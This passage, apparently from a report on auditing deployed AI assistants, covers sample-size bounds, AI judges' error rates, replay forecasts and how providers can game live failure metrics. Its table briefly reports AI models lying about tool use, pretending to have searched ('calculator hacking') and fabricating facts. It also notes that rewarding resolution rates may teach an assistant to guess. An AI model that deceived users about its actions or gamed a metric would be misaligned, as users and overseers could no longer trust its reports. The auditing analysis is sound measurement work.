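The provider also claims that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. Suppose it judges *n* random conversations and finds none. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

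A clean sample of 1,000 conversations therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To support "below 1 in 100,000", the provider needs about 300,000 clean conversations, almost a third of its monthly traffic. At two minutes each, judging them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time employee. A company with 10,000 conversations a month would have to judge all of them for two and a half years, and the assistant would probably change several times in that period.

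An assistant that only just meets the claim would almost certainly fail this test. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 conversations would contain three serious failures on average and would have only a 5% chance of containing none. An assistant ten times safer would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure. After one failure, the provider would need about 474,000 conversations to support the same claim.

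An AI judge can reduce the number of conversations people have to read, but not the number that must be sampled. With a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.90, it would flag about 20,000 good conversations a month and catch nine of the ten serious failures. People reviewing every flag could remove the false alarms but would not see the failure the judge missed. The clean sample therefore has to grow to about 333,000 conversations. Sensitivity is also hard to establish when the provider has few known serious failures to test the judge on. Catching nine out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.56 to nearly 1.

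A provider can also sample suspicious conversations at a higher rate and give each one less weight in the total. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this for failures too rare to show up in a replay, and OpenAI has a method called LASER for finding the conversations most worth evaluating. This helps count the kinds of failure that the selection method can detect. But to show that the remaining conversations are clean, the provider still has to sample them at random, and the 3/*n* limit applies to that sample too.

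OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic. Its researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred at a rate of at least 2.86 in 100,000. The simple 3/*n* bound for a sample of that size is 0.43 in 100,000, but it applies when the type of failure is known and the judge never misses it.

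### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Customers will want to check a live score every day, but an ordinary 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty. If the provider draws a new sample each day and the assistant's failure rate never changes, the chance that at least one of 30 daily intervals misses is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Some misses will make the assistant look worse than it is, and the customer will complain about a problem that doesn't exist. The provider can also choose a day when a miss makes the assistant look better than it is to announce an improvement.

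Pooling all the data so far makes the daily results more alike, but with 20 equally spaced checks of the growing sample, the chance of at least one miss is still about 25%, and it keeps rising with further checks.

One solution is to divide the 5% among all the checks. For 30 checks, each interval gets an error probability of 0.17% and is about 60% wider than an ordinary one. If the number of checks isn't known in advance, check number *k* can get 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)), which gives the first check 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the third 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Statisticians call such a schedule alpha-spending. Medical trials use related designs when researchers check results before the trial ends.

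Lonkar also points to confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with a 95% chance of all containing the true value. The customer can check the results at any time, and the provider gains nothing by stopping when they happen to look good. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, so a real decline takes longer to confirm. If the provider changes the assistant, it should start a new series, because pooling data from the old version would hide the effect of the change.

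### How well replayed traffic predicted live rates

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* is the most detailed published comparison of forecasts from replayed traffic with rates of misbehaviour after release. It covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in real use. The AI judges used for the forecasts then marked a sample of real conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

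Some of the forecasts were close and others were badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, most of the replay's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast in the study was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for the answer. When a rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

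Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average error was slightly larger. Replay was more useful for behaviours that changed substantially, giving the better estimate in 8 of 11 cases. A provider can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much, so replay works better as a warning of change than as a substitute for measuring after release.

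Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Copying is especially hard for agents, because a replayed support assistant must not pay a refund twice. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions, OpenAI had another model invent the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

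Comparing the study's forecasts with real traffic can't reveal errors that the judges make in both, because OpenAI used the same judges for each. It checked the judges beforehand but didn't correct the rates for their errors. A judge that wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 good replies would add 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two would still agree. That error would be larger than several of the rates the study measured.

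Fixing the forecasts and scoring rules in advance helped expose mistakes. The researchers had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the replay look better by comparison. They disclosed and corrected the error, even though the correction weakened their main result.

### Declines that users noticed first

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three infrastructure bugs. One of them, introduced on August 5, sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

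Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints also seemed to contradict one another because the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms.

Random sampling might have missed the early stage too. Suppose the faulty servers had made the support assistant fail 10% of the time instead of 1%. With 0.8% of traffic on those servers, the overall failure rate would rise only to 1.07%, too small an increase to detect in 10,000 conversations. With 16% of traffic on them, it would rise to 2.44%, which is easy to detect. Logging which server handled each request could reveal the problem earlier. About 80 of the 10,000 conversations would come from the faulty servers, and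 about eight of those would fail, compared with fewer than one at the normal rate.

The bug also shows why counting requests can understate the harm. Once a faulty server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Clustered failures like these contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so a confidence interval that treats every request as independent will be too narrow. Sampling by user or by whole conversation avoids this problem.

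Anthropic promised to run its quality tests continuously on its production systems. This would help detect faulty servers, but test questions still differ from what users do. In spring 2026, users again reported a decline, this time in Claude Code. Nolan (2026) covered the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, nine days before the company's explanation.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the product. A bug introduced on March 26 deleted the model's earlier reasoning after every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A test that sends a question and marks the answer is unlikely to include such a pause. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in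 one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it. The third change, made on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Anthropic knew that this slightly reduced quality, and it reversed the change in April because users disliked the trade-off.

At first, neither staff use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the problems. Anthropic credits users' reports and reproducible examples with helping it find the causes in both cases. An auditor can use such reports to decide where to look, but can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many users had the same problem but didn't report it.

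### The state of practice

No recognised standard requires all six steps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on three workshops that NIST staff held in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and on their review of 87 papers. It found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but few established methods. Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines, performance baselines and thresholds for taking action. One said that measuring uncertainty was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Some systems scatter their logs across many machines, which makes even the first step difficult. The report doesn't estimate how common each problem is, but it shows that an auditor can't expect to find a complete log or a published interval.

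Privacy limits what anyone can sample. OpenAI's replay study used only conversations from people who had allowed the company to use their data. It left out temporary chats, business customers, software developers' traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates describe only the remaining traffic. The overall failure rate becomes less certain as more traffic is excluded. If the support assistant fails in 1% of the conversations that the provider may read, and 20% are off limits, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, though the upper end is very unlikely.

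Outsiders have even less access because, according to OpenAI, laboratories usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. The company therefore tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, but the forecasts are much too imprecise to verify a claimed failure rate of 1%.

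The judge may also lack the facts. Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live data often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. The Air Canada chatbot's answer about bereavement discounts would have looked helpful to a judge who didn't know the airline's policy, and the customer discovered the mistake only when he claimed the money. A provider can mark its latest figures as provisional and judge the same sample again a few months later, after complaints and disputed payments have come in. OpenAI also has AI judges search past conversations for users who became more upset as they went on, even if nobody reported an error. This can find failures that a simple check would miss, but people also get upset for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

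Finally, the failure rate can change because users make different kinds of requests over time. Suppose the support assistant fails on 5% of refund requests and 0.5% of everything else. If refunds make up 10% of its traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.95%. If their share rises to 30% over a holiday season, the overall rate rises to 1.85%, although the assistant works exactly as before. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, though the company also changed the models' instructions during those periods. A provider can account for a changing mix of requests by publishing a separate rate for each kind and calculating the overall rate with fixed shares.

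Fixed shares don't help if users adapt to the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list such adaptation among the reasons auditors should treat every live rate as uncertain. Customers who learn that the assistant mishandles complicated refunds may phone about those and use the assistant only for simple ones. Its failure rate on refunds will then fall even though it hasn't improved. An auditor may notice this by also tracking the number of refund requests and the number of customers who ask for a person.

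## How live measurement can still be gamed

Random sampling and a corrected judge protect a live score only if the provider applies them to all of its traffic and publishes the results in full and on time. The provider of the support assistant keeps the log, decides which conversations count and releases the figure. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta on content moderation, points out that the people who measure a system's quality share its rulebook, training and tools. If the rulebook is wrong or the sample leaves out part of the traffic, they may be unable to tell. A provider can also introduce such flaws on purpose to raise its score.

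### Leaving out the hard cases

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of conversations, so a provider can lower it by changing which conversations it counts. Suppose 20,000 of the support assistant's customers ask for a person each month, and the assistant had already failed 6,000 of them. The provider might label these conversations "transferred" and leave them out of the count. The table compares this with other choices. It assumes that 100,000 conversations concern refunds and that 5,500 of those fail.

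| What the provider does | Conversations counted | Failures counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.00% |
| Leaves out a random 100,000 conversations | 900,000 | about 9,000 | 1.00% |
| Leaves out all refund requests | 900,000 | 4,500 | 0.50% |
| Leaves out customers who asked for a person | 980,000 | 4,000 | 0.41% |
| Adds 250,000 sessions that contain only a greeting | 1,250,000 | 10,000 | 0.80% |

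Excluding conversations lowers the failure rate only if they fail more often than the rest. This is why leaving out 2% of the traffic cuts the rate by more than half, even though leaving out a random 10% has no effect. The serious-failure rate is even easier to change, because the provider can bring it to zero by excluding only ten conversations a month.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, describes the same problem in AI code review, where a system discards doubtful findings before anyone scores the rest. If the discarded findings are more likely to be wrong, the error rate falls, but the report doesn't show how many real defects were discarded with them. Kwon's remedy is to check the discarded findings before marking a review as complete.

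This check would take the provider of the support assistant very little work. If people judge a random 1,000 of the 20,000 excluded conversations, they should find that about 30% failed, give or take 3 points. Adding these failures back brings the overall failure rate to 1%. The extra uncertainty is only 0.06 points, because the excluded conversations are a small part of the traffic. An auditor therefore needs a count of exclusions for each reason and access to the excluded conversations, but doesn't need to read many of them.

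Some exclusions are legitimate, such as leaving spam and the provider's own test messages out of a failure rate. Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays family doctors for meeting treatment targets, lets them remove patients from a target, for example because a medicine is unsuitable. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* notes that removing a patient may reflect good care or may be a way to earn more by shrinking the eligible population.

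The evidence on whether doctors gamed these exclusions is mixed. According to *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, several reviews found that doctors could game them. Doctors were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses, and excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. This doesn't prove gaming, because the same pattern would appear if doctors excluded patients who were too ill for the standard treatment. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* cites a large study that found generally low exclusion rates and little evidence of widespread gaming. But the higher death rate does show that excluded patients differed from the rest, so results for the remaining patients don't represent all patients.

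A provider also has to decide how to count conversations that its judge can't process, perhaps because part of the log is missing. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review medical records, counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong. If the support assistant had 5,000 unreadable conversations, previously counted as successes, this rule would raise its failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. The rule may overstate the assistant's failures, but it gives the provider a reason to repair the log.

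Denominators can also be too large. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, 1.65 times the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists combined. Google blamed possible overcounting on the difficulty of recognising one person across several devices, although the figures covered signed-in users. Dividing the number of harmful events by an inflated user count would make the service look safer than it is. Checking the support assistant's log against customers' bills would reveal surplus conversations as well as missing ones.

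### Handing difficult conversations to someone else

A provider can also lower an assistant's failure rate by sending difficult conversations to staff, a phone line or a second assistant that the score doesn't cover. The rate will fall even if the assistant has become no better at the requests it still handles. These handovers are often the right thing to do. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the documentation for its agent-building software, gives the example of a customer who wants to transfer more than $25,000, which a business rule sends to a person.

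*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) shows how hard it is to compare systems that decline different numbers of cases. The study tested several ways of using a language model to assess job-interview answers. The model could recommend the candidate, recommend against the candidate or defer. On 216 test answers, the method with the lowest error rate deferred 62 and disagreed with the reference verdict on 3 of the other 154, or 1.95%. Another method decided 200 and disagreed on 9, or 4.5%. These rates alone don't show whether the first method judged answers better or only avoided the difficult ones. Comparing the two methods on the answers both decided would help.

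Extra caution can also discard good decisions. One of Alsayed's methods withheld a recommendation if it changed when the same interview answer was reworded. The check blocked 11 decisions, ten of which agreed with the reference verdicts. The interview answers were synthetic and an AI model helped produce the reference verdicts, so the study is weak evidence about real hiring. Still, it shows why a provider should publish the share of cases its system decides alongside its error rate.

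*CliniCARE-Bench* goes further and reports separate rates for giving a definite verdict when the system should have abstained and for abstaining when it could have decided. The provider of the support assistant could likewise report how often the assistant kept a conversation it should have handed over, and how often it handed over one it could have resolved. Sending every difficult customer to staff would then improve the first figure but worsen the second.

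Some companies count certain handovers to staff as successes. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a business pays $0.99 when Fin, Intercom's AI support agent, solves a customer's problem, and the same when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a member of staff. It pays nothing if Fin hands over because the customer asked for a person. These rules make sense for billing, but the number of paid outcomes is a poor measure of how many problems Fin solved. Microsoft separates intended handovers, which follow a business rule, from those that happen because the user is stuck or asks for help. An auditor could use this distinction to see which kind is growing.

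### Counting silence as success

Most customers don't say whether an answer helped. If a customer leaves after an answer and doesn't ask for more help within a set period (24 hours on Fin's pricing page), Fin records an "assumed resolution". Sher confirms that this includes customers who leave frustrated, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to staff. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, but the rule doesn't mention customers who phone instead or give up.

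Suppose customers complain about 3,000 of the support assistant's 10,000 failures and leave quietly after the other 7,000. Counting silence as success would produce a failure rate of 0.3%. The provider could lower the measured rate further by making it harder to complain, for instance by hiding the button for reaching a person.

The rule for counting a conversation as resolved can affect how an assistant behaves. Intercom records a resolution if Fin guesses what the customer meant and the customer leaves, but not if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply. A provider that trained an assistant to raise its resolution rate might therefore teach it to guess when it should ask. Microsoft's software similarly counts a timed-out session as resolved if the agent wasn't waiting for the user's input, and as abandoned if it was. Developers can also set the outcome in a tool's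 code, including to "confirmed" success, so an auditor should check whether the customer confirmed it.

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) shows how much a resolution rate can depend on the way unconfirmed cases are counted. Until May 2026, the company's automated resolution rate included only "verified" resolutions, for which it had additional signs that the customer's problem was solved. The new rate also includes "contained" ones, which the AI agent handled without staff or follow-up. If half of all conversations were verified and another fifth contained, the rate would rise from 50% to 70% even if the agent stayed the same. Zendesk warned customers that the rate might rise, applied the new categories to up to two years of past data and continued to bill only for verified resolutions.

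Content moderation has the same problem with users who don't appeal. A removed post that nobody appeals may have broken the rules, or its author may not have known how to appeal. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of removals that were eligible for appeal. The equivalent for the support assistant is the share of customers who had a working way to report a problem. Checking a random sample of conversations without complaints against the payment records is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on who complains.

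### Publishing bad figures late

Some failures surface only weeks after the conversation. A provider that publishes its March failure rate on April 1 may know of only 6,000 of the month's 10,000 failures, and so report 0.6% when the true rate is 1%. The provider may be honestly reporting what it knows at the time, but the figure becomes misleading if the provider never revises it.

A provider with growing traffic can understate its failure rate by dividing failures discovered late by the current month's traffic. Suppose every failure takes a month to surface and traffic grows by 20% a month. In April, the provider learns of 10,000 failures from March's 1,000,000 conversations, a rate of 1%. If it divides them by April's 1,200,000 conversations instead, it gets 0.83%, and it will keep understating the rate by the same proportion for as long as traffic grows at that pace. Agarwal and colleagues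 avoid this with fixed cohorts, which count each failure against the month in which the conversation took place, no matter when the failure is discovered.

With a fixed cohort, an auditor can reject a claim before every complaint has arrived, because later complaints can only add to the count of failures. In the Meta paper's example, a platform removes one million posts after promising that at most 3% of removals will be wrong. If it eventually reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, the count will pass the limit of 30,000 once about 64% of the appeals have arrived. If it eventually reverses 150,000, the count will pass the limit at 20%. This assumes that the reversals correct real mistakes and aren't goodwill gestures. A count below the limit doesn't prove the claim, since more failures may still surface and some never will.

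Deliberate delay is hard to recognise because real reporting systems are untidy. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database "without undue delay". Trujillo and colleagues examined about 630 million records from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025, along with the first summary reports in the EU's new standard format. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Facebook and Instagram submitted no records for two days in late July, then caught up on August 1. Some platforms followed different procedures for the database and the summary reports, so the two gave conflicting information. The study doesn't show that any platform did this to hide bad results. To distinguish faults from deliberate delay, an auditor needs fixed deadlines and a record of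 every missed one, so they can check whether reports tend to be late for months with bad results.

### A benchmark for gaming repeated audits

Even with fixed deadlines, an auditor can rarely verify every report. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated what a company could do between checks. In the July 2026 version, the simulation has 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports. Each round has three steps:

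1. The true score of the company's AI system changes slightly at random. It is a measure of fairness between 0 and 1, and higher is better.
2. The company reports a score and the number of cases behind it, either 1,000 or 100.
3. The auditor verifies the report or skips it, according to a plan that the auditor chose at the start and the company knows. Verification reveals the true score exactly.

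The auditor flags a report if

|reported score − true score| > ε + 1.96 × √(reported score × (1 − reported score) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and ε is any extra tolerance the regulator allows, which is zero in the main experiments. The rest of the right-hand side is the usual 95% margin for sampling error. At a reported score of 0.5 with 1,000 cases, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.031. With 100 cases, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 0.098. So if the company adds 0.05 to its score, the auditor will catch it with 1,000 cases but miss it with 100.

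The benchmark includes five reporting strategies:

- Delay reports the true score from two rounds earlier.
- Drift adds 0.05 to the true score in every round.
- Cherry-pick reports the highest of five noisy estimates, as a company might if it could choose among definitions of the metric.
- Attrition takes effect when the true score is below 0.40. The company then cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 0.05.
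- OffAuditDrift reports honestly when an audit is due and adds 0.05 in every other round.

Burnat and Davidson ran each strategy against five audit policies, 30 times each with different random seeds. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor detected the strategy, counting an undetected run as 12 rounds. The true score starts at 0.5, except for Attrition, where it starts at 0.30 so that the strategy takes effect.

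| Strategy | One audit | An audit every third round | Four random rounds, dates known | Every third round, at least 500 cases required | Two audits, then every round after a gap above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| OffAuditDrift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

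The auditor always catches Drift at the first audit, so only the date of that audit matters. The single audit caught Delay in about a quarter of the runs. Delay is a weak strategy in this simulation because the true score is as likely to rise as to fall, so an old figure is often worse than the current one. If a system were steadily getting worse, old figures would consistently overstate its score.

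An auditor can notice a gap without being able to prove it, as happens with Attrition, the last policy in the table. The auditor sees a gap of 0.05 at the first audit and starts checking every round, but none of these checks produces a finding because the small sample keeps the threshold near 0.098.

#### Known and secret audit dates

OffAuditDrift escapes every policy because the company knows when the audits will happen. Random dates don't help if the auditor announces them in advance. Burnat and Davidson therefore repeated the experiment with four random dates that the auditor kept secret. They tested a company that inflated its score in every round and one that guessed four audit dates and reported honestly on those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first company and 2.1 for the second.

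The 1.3 alone does not show an improvement for the auditor, since constant inflation took just as long to detect when the dates were public. Secrecy stopped the company from hiding inflation by behaving well only on audit dates. A company that tries to guess the four audit dates out of 12 escapes detection only if it gets all four right, a 1 in 495 chance.

A more careful company would cheat less often. If it inflates its score in only one of the 12 rounds, four secret audits have a one-in-three chance of including that round. If it does so in two rounds, the chance of catching it at least once is 58%, and in four rounds 86%. Secret audits are therefore likely to catch repeated cheating but may miss a single inflated report, such as one published just before a large customer renews its contract. The auditor can add a check whenever the company has an unusual amount to gain.

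Whether a company would take a one-in-three risk depends on the penalty, and the benchmark doesn't model penalties or profits. The simulated companies also don't learn from being caught. The five strategies are therefore examples of what a company could do, not necessarily its best choices. All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose the bias of 0.05 and the two sample sizes so that the strategies would have an effect. They don't estimate how often real companies behave this way.

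An auditor of the support assistant could get the benefit of secrecy by choosing which months to verify after the provider has published its monthly rates. This resembles drawing the sample of conversations after the assistant has replied. The method works only if the provider keeps logs that it can't alter or delete before the audit.

#### Minimum sample sizes

Auditing every round would defeat OffAuditDrift but not Attrition, which uses a small sample to conceal bias. Burnat and Davidson show that auditors face this problem when they fix their dates in advance and use the threshold above as their only test. For reported scores near 0.5, biases between 0.031 and 0.098 are visible with 1,000 cases but not with 100. They don't claim that gaming can never be prevented, and one of their policies stops Attrition by requiring at least 500 cases. With 500 cases, the threshold is 0.044, so a bias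 of 0.05 is visible.

Shrinking the sample also changes who bears the hidden harm. Burnat and Davidson multiply the bias by the number of people affected. With an audit every third round, Drift produces 400 among people in the sample (eight unaudited rounds, times 1,000 people, times a bias of 0.05). Attrition produces 39 among people in the sample and 534 among those the company left out. An auditor who looked only at the published sample would therefore think Attrition had done much less damage than Drift. Burnat and Davidson don't treat these figures as estimates of real welfare or add them together.

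An honest company with only 400 cases falls below the minimum sample size in every round. Under the benchmark's rule, it looks the same as a company that has 1,000 cases and hides 600. Burnat and Davidson suggest that better rules would track sample size over time. A sudden drop from 1,000 to 100 just as the score worsens deserves an explanation, but a steady 400 may be all the company has.

Auditing more often also raises the chance of wrongly flagging an honest company. In a separate test, an honest company's reports varied only because of sampling error. A single audit wrongly flagged it in 5% of runs, but four audits at fixed intervals did so at least once in 16.5%. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the audits, as with daily checks of a live score, lowered the four-audit rate to 4%.

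The minimum sample size for the support assistant should depend on how large a false claim the auditor wants to catch. Suppose the provider reports a failure rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%. By the benchmark's formula, the threshold is 0.62 percentage points with 500 conversations and 0.44 with 1,000, so the auditor would miss the 0.5-point difference with 500 conversations but catch it with 1,000. Catching it takes about 765 conversations by this formula, and more in practice, because the auditor's estimate of the true rate will usually come from a sample too.

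The formula is also unreliable when failures are rare. If the provider reports no failures, the threshold is zero, and the auditor would flag the report whenever the true rate is above zero. But an honestly drawn sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no failures when the true rate is 1%. For reports of zero failures, the auditor should use the 3/*n* bound instead.

A small provider with 300 conversations a month can pool three months of conversations to get above 765, as long as it hasn't changed the assistant during that time. Until then, the auditor can record that the evidence is insufficient, which is fairer than recording a violation and safer than accepting the score.

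## Declaring the calibration version behind a score

A provider can count every conversation, publish on time and still move its score by changing how it judges the conversations. The support assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, so at a true failure rate of 1% it flags 2.88% of conversations. If the provider switches to a judge with a specificity of 0.99, the flagged rate becomes

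0.90 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0189, or 1.89%.

A customer who sees only the flagged rate will think a third of the failures have gone, although the assistant hasn't changed. Correcting for the judge's errors brings both figures back to 1%, but only if the provider updates the error rates along with the judge. With the new judge and the old specificity, the correction gives about −0.1%, which is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch would give a wrong number that looks plausible. To compare two months, a customer therefore needs to know which settings produced each score. A calibration version's label is useful only with a record of the settings it stands for.

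### What the version record contains

The record should let an auditor recalculate the score from the same conversations. For the support assistant, it might look like this.

| Entry | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | Which outcomes count as failures | A wrong answer, an unauthorised refund or a leak of another customer's data |
| Judge and its prompt | Who or what marks the conversations, and the exact instructions | An AI model, with the full text of its prompt |
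| Thresholds | Where a rating turns into a failure or a serious failure | Serious if the customer or the company loses more than $500 |
| Weights | How much each failure counts | Every failure counts once |
| Exclusions | Which conversations stay out of the count | Spam and the provider's own test messages |
| Reference data | The human labels used to measure the judge's errors, and the results | 10,000 good and 100 failed conversations; sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98 |
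| Model snapshots | The exact versions of the judge and the assistant | Two dated identifiers |
| Effective date | The first conversations scored this way | April 1 |
| Reason for change | Why this version replaced the last one | The old judge's maker withdrew it |

"Calibration version" is not a standard term, and no standard requires these nine entries, but researchers have separately recommended parts of the list. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, ties each test verdict to the versions of the code and of the program that checked it, and to the environment in which the check ran, because a higher score can come from an easier test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends publishing the exact rule that turns a model's text into a mark. Existing templates have gaps. For example, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that EvalCards, a template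 for describing evaluation methods, doesn't yet cover how well the judges agree with one another.

The declaration needs to include the judge model's prompt as well as its name. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI models labeled business texts, small changes in prompt wording or model choice could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

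Providers also need to state how they chose a threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) tested four AI judges that estimated the probability that a programming solution would be accepted. It compared thresholds tuned on the solutions being judged with thresholds tuned on other solutions. In one test condition, using a threshold from other solutions lowered the quality of decisions by 45.7% for Claude and 62.5% for OpenAI's model, but made no difference for Gemini. A provider that tunes its threshold on the same conversations it reports may therefore make its judge look much better than it will be on later conversations. The judges also used very few distinct probabilities, sometimes only eight, so one small change to a threshold may have no effect while the next reclassifies many cases at once.

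Even a complete record is of little use if the conversations haven't been kept. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* recommends keeping the full text of every output so that others can rescore it if the original scoring rule turns out to be faulty. The provider of the support assistant would have to keep the conversations, the judge's replies and the payment records it consulted.

### Definition shopping

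Definition shopping means calculating a score in several defensible ways and publishing the most flattering result. The provider of the support assistant could count failures per conversation or per customer, include or exclude conversations that customers abandoned, and treat a corrected mistake as a failure or a success. Choosing among these definitions after seeing the results biases the published score, even if the provider could honestly defend each choice.

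The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let five definitions give five independent estimates, each correct on average and normally distributed around the true score with standard deviation σ. The highest of the five will exceed the true score by 1.163σ on average. With σ = 0.04, the inflation is

1.163 × 0.04 = 0.047.

The Cherry-pick strategy in Burnat and Davidson's compliance benchmark uses exactly this set-up. With audits every third round, the average gap in the simulation was 0.045 (standard error 0.003), which agrees with the arithmetic.

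Real definitions overlap because they use the same conversations. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.75, the average inflation halves to 0.023. Adding definitions increases the inflation slowly, from 1.16σ for five independent ones to 1.54σ for ten. For a failure rate, the provider would pick the lowest estimate. If each of five independent estimates had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a true rate of 1% would appear as 0.88% on average.

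Published measures leave plenty of room for such choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates a model's success rate to how long each task takes a person. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives to the standard curve changed the result by a factor of about 1.5, or about 2 when the required success rate was 80% instead of half. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, although the horizons of most other models changed by only 5% to 10%.

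METR avoided definition shopping by publishing these alternatives next to its own figure, and most of them fell within that figure's very wide confidence intervals. But a company that calculated all the versions privately could advertise the longest horizon and still describe its method truthfully.

According to Camuffo and colleagues, trying prompts until an AI judge gives the desired result is like "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one looks statistically significant. Their work suggests that AI judges have made this much easier. With human judges, each attempt means paying people to read thousands of conversations again. An AI judge can repeat the work overnight with a new prompt, and nobody outside will know how many prompts the researchers tried before the published one.

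Choosing the definition before seeing the results removes this bias. In the simple case above, any one of the five estimates is right on average, so a provider that commits to one in advance gains nothing, though its score will still vary by chance. The provider must also keep the same definition from month to month, because switching whenever another one looks better would bring the bias back.

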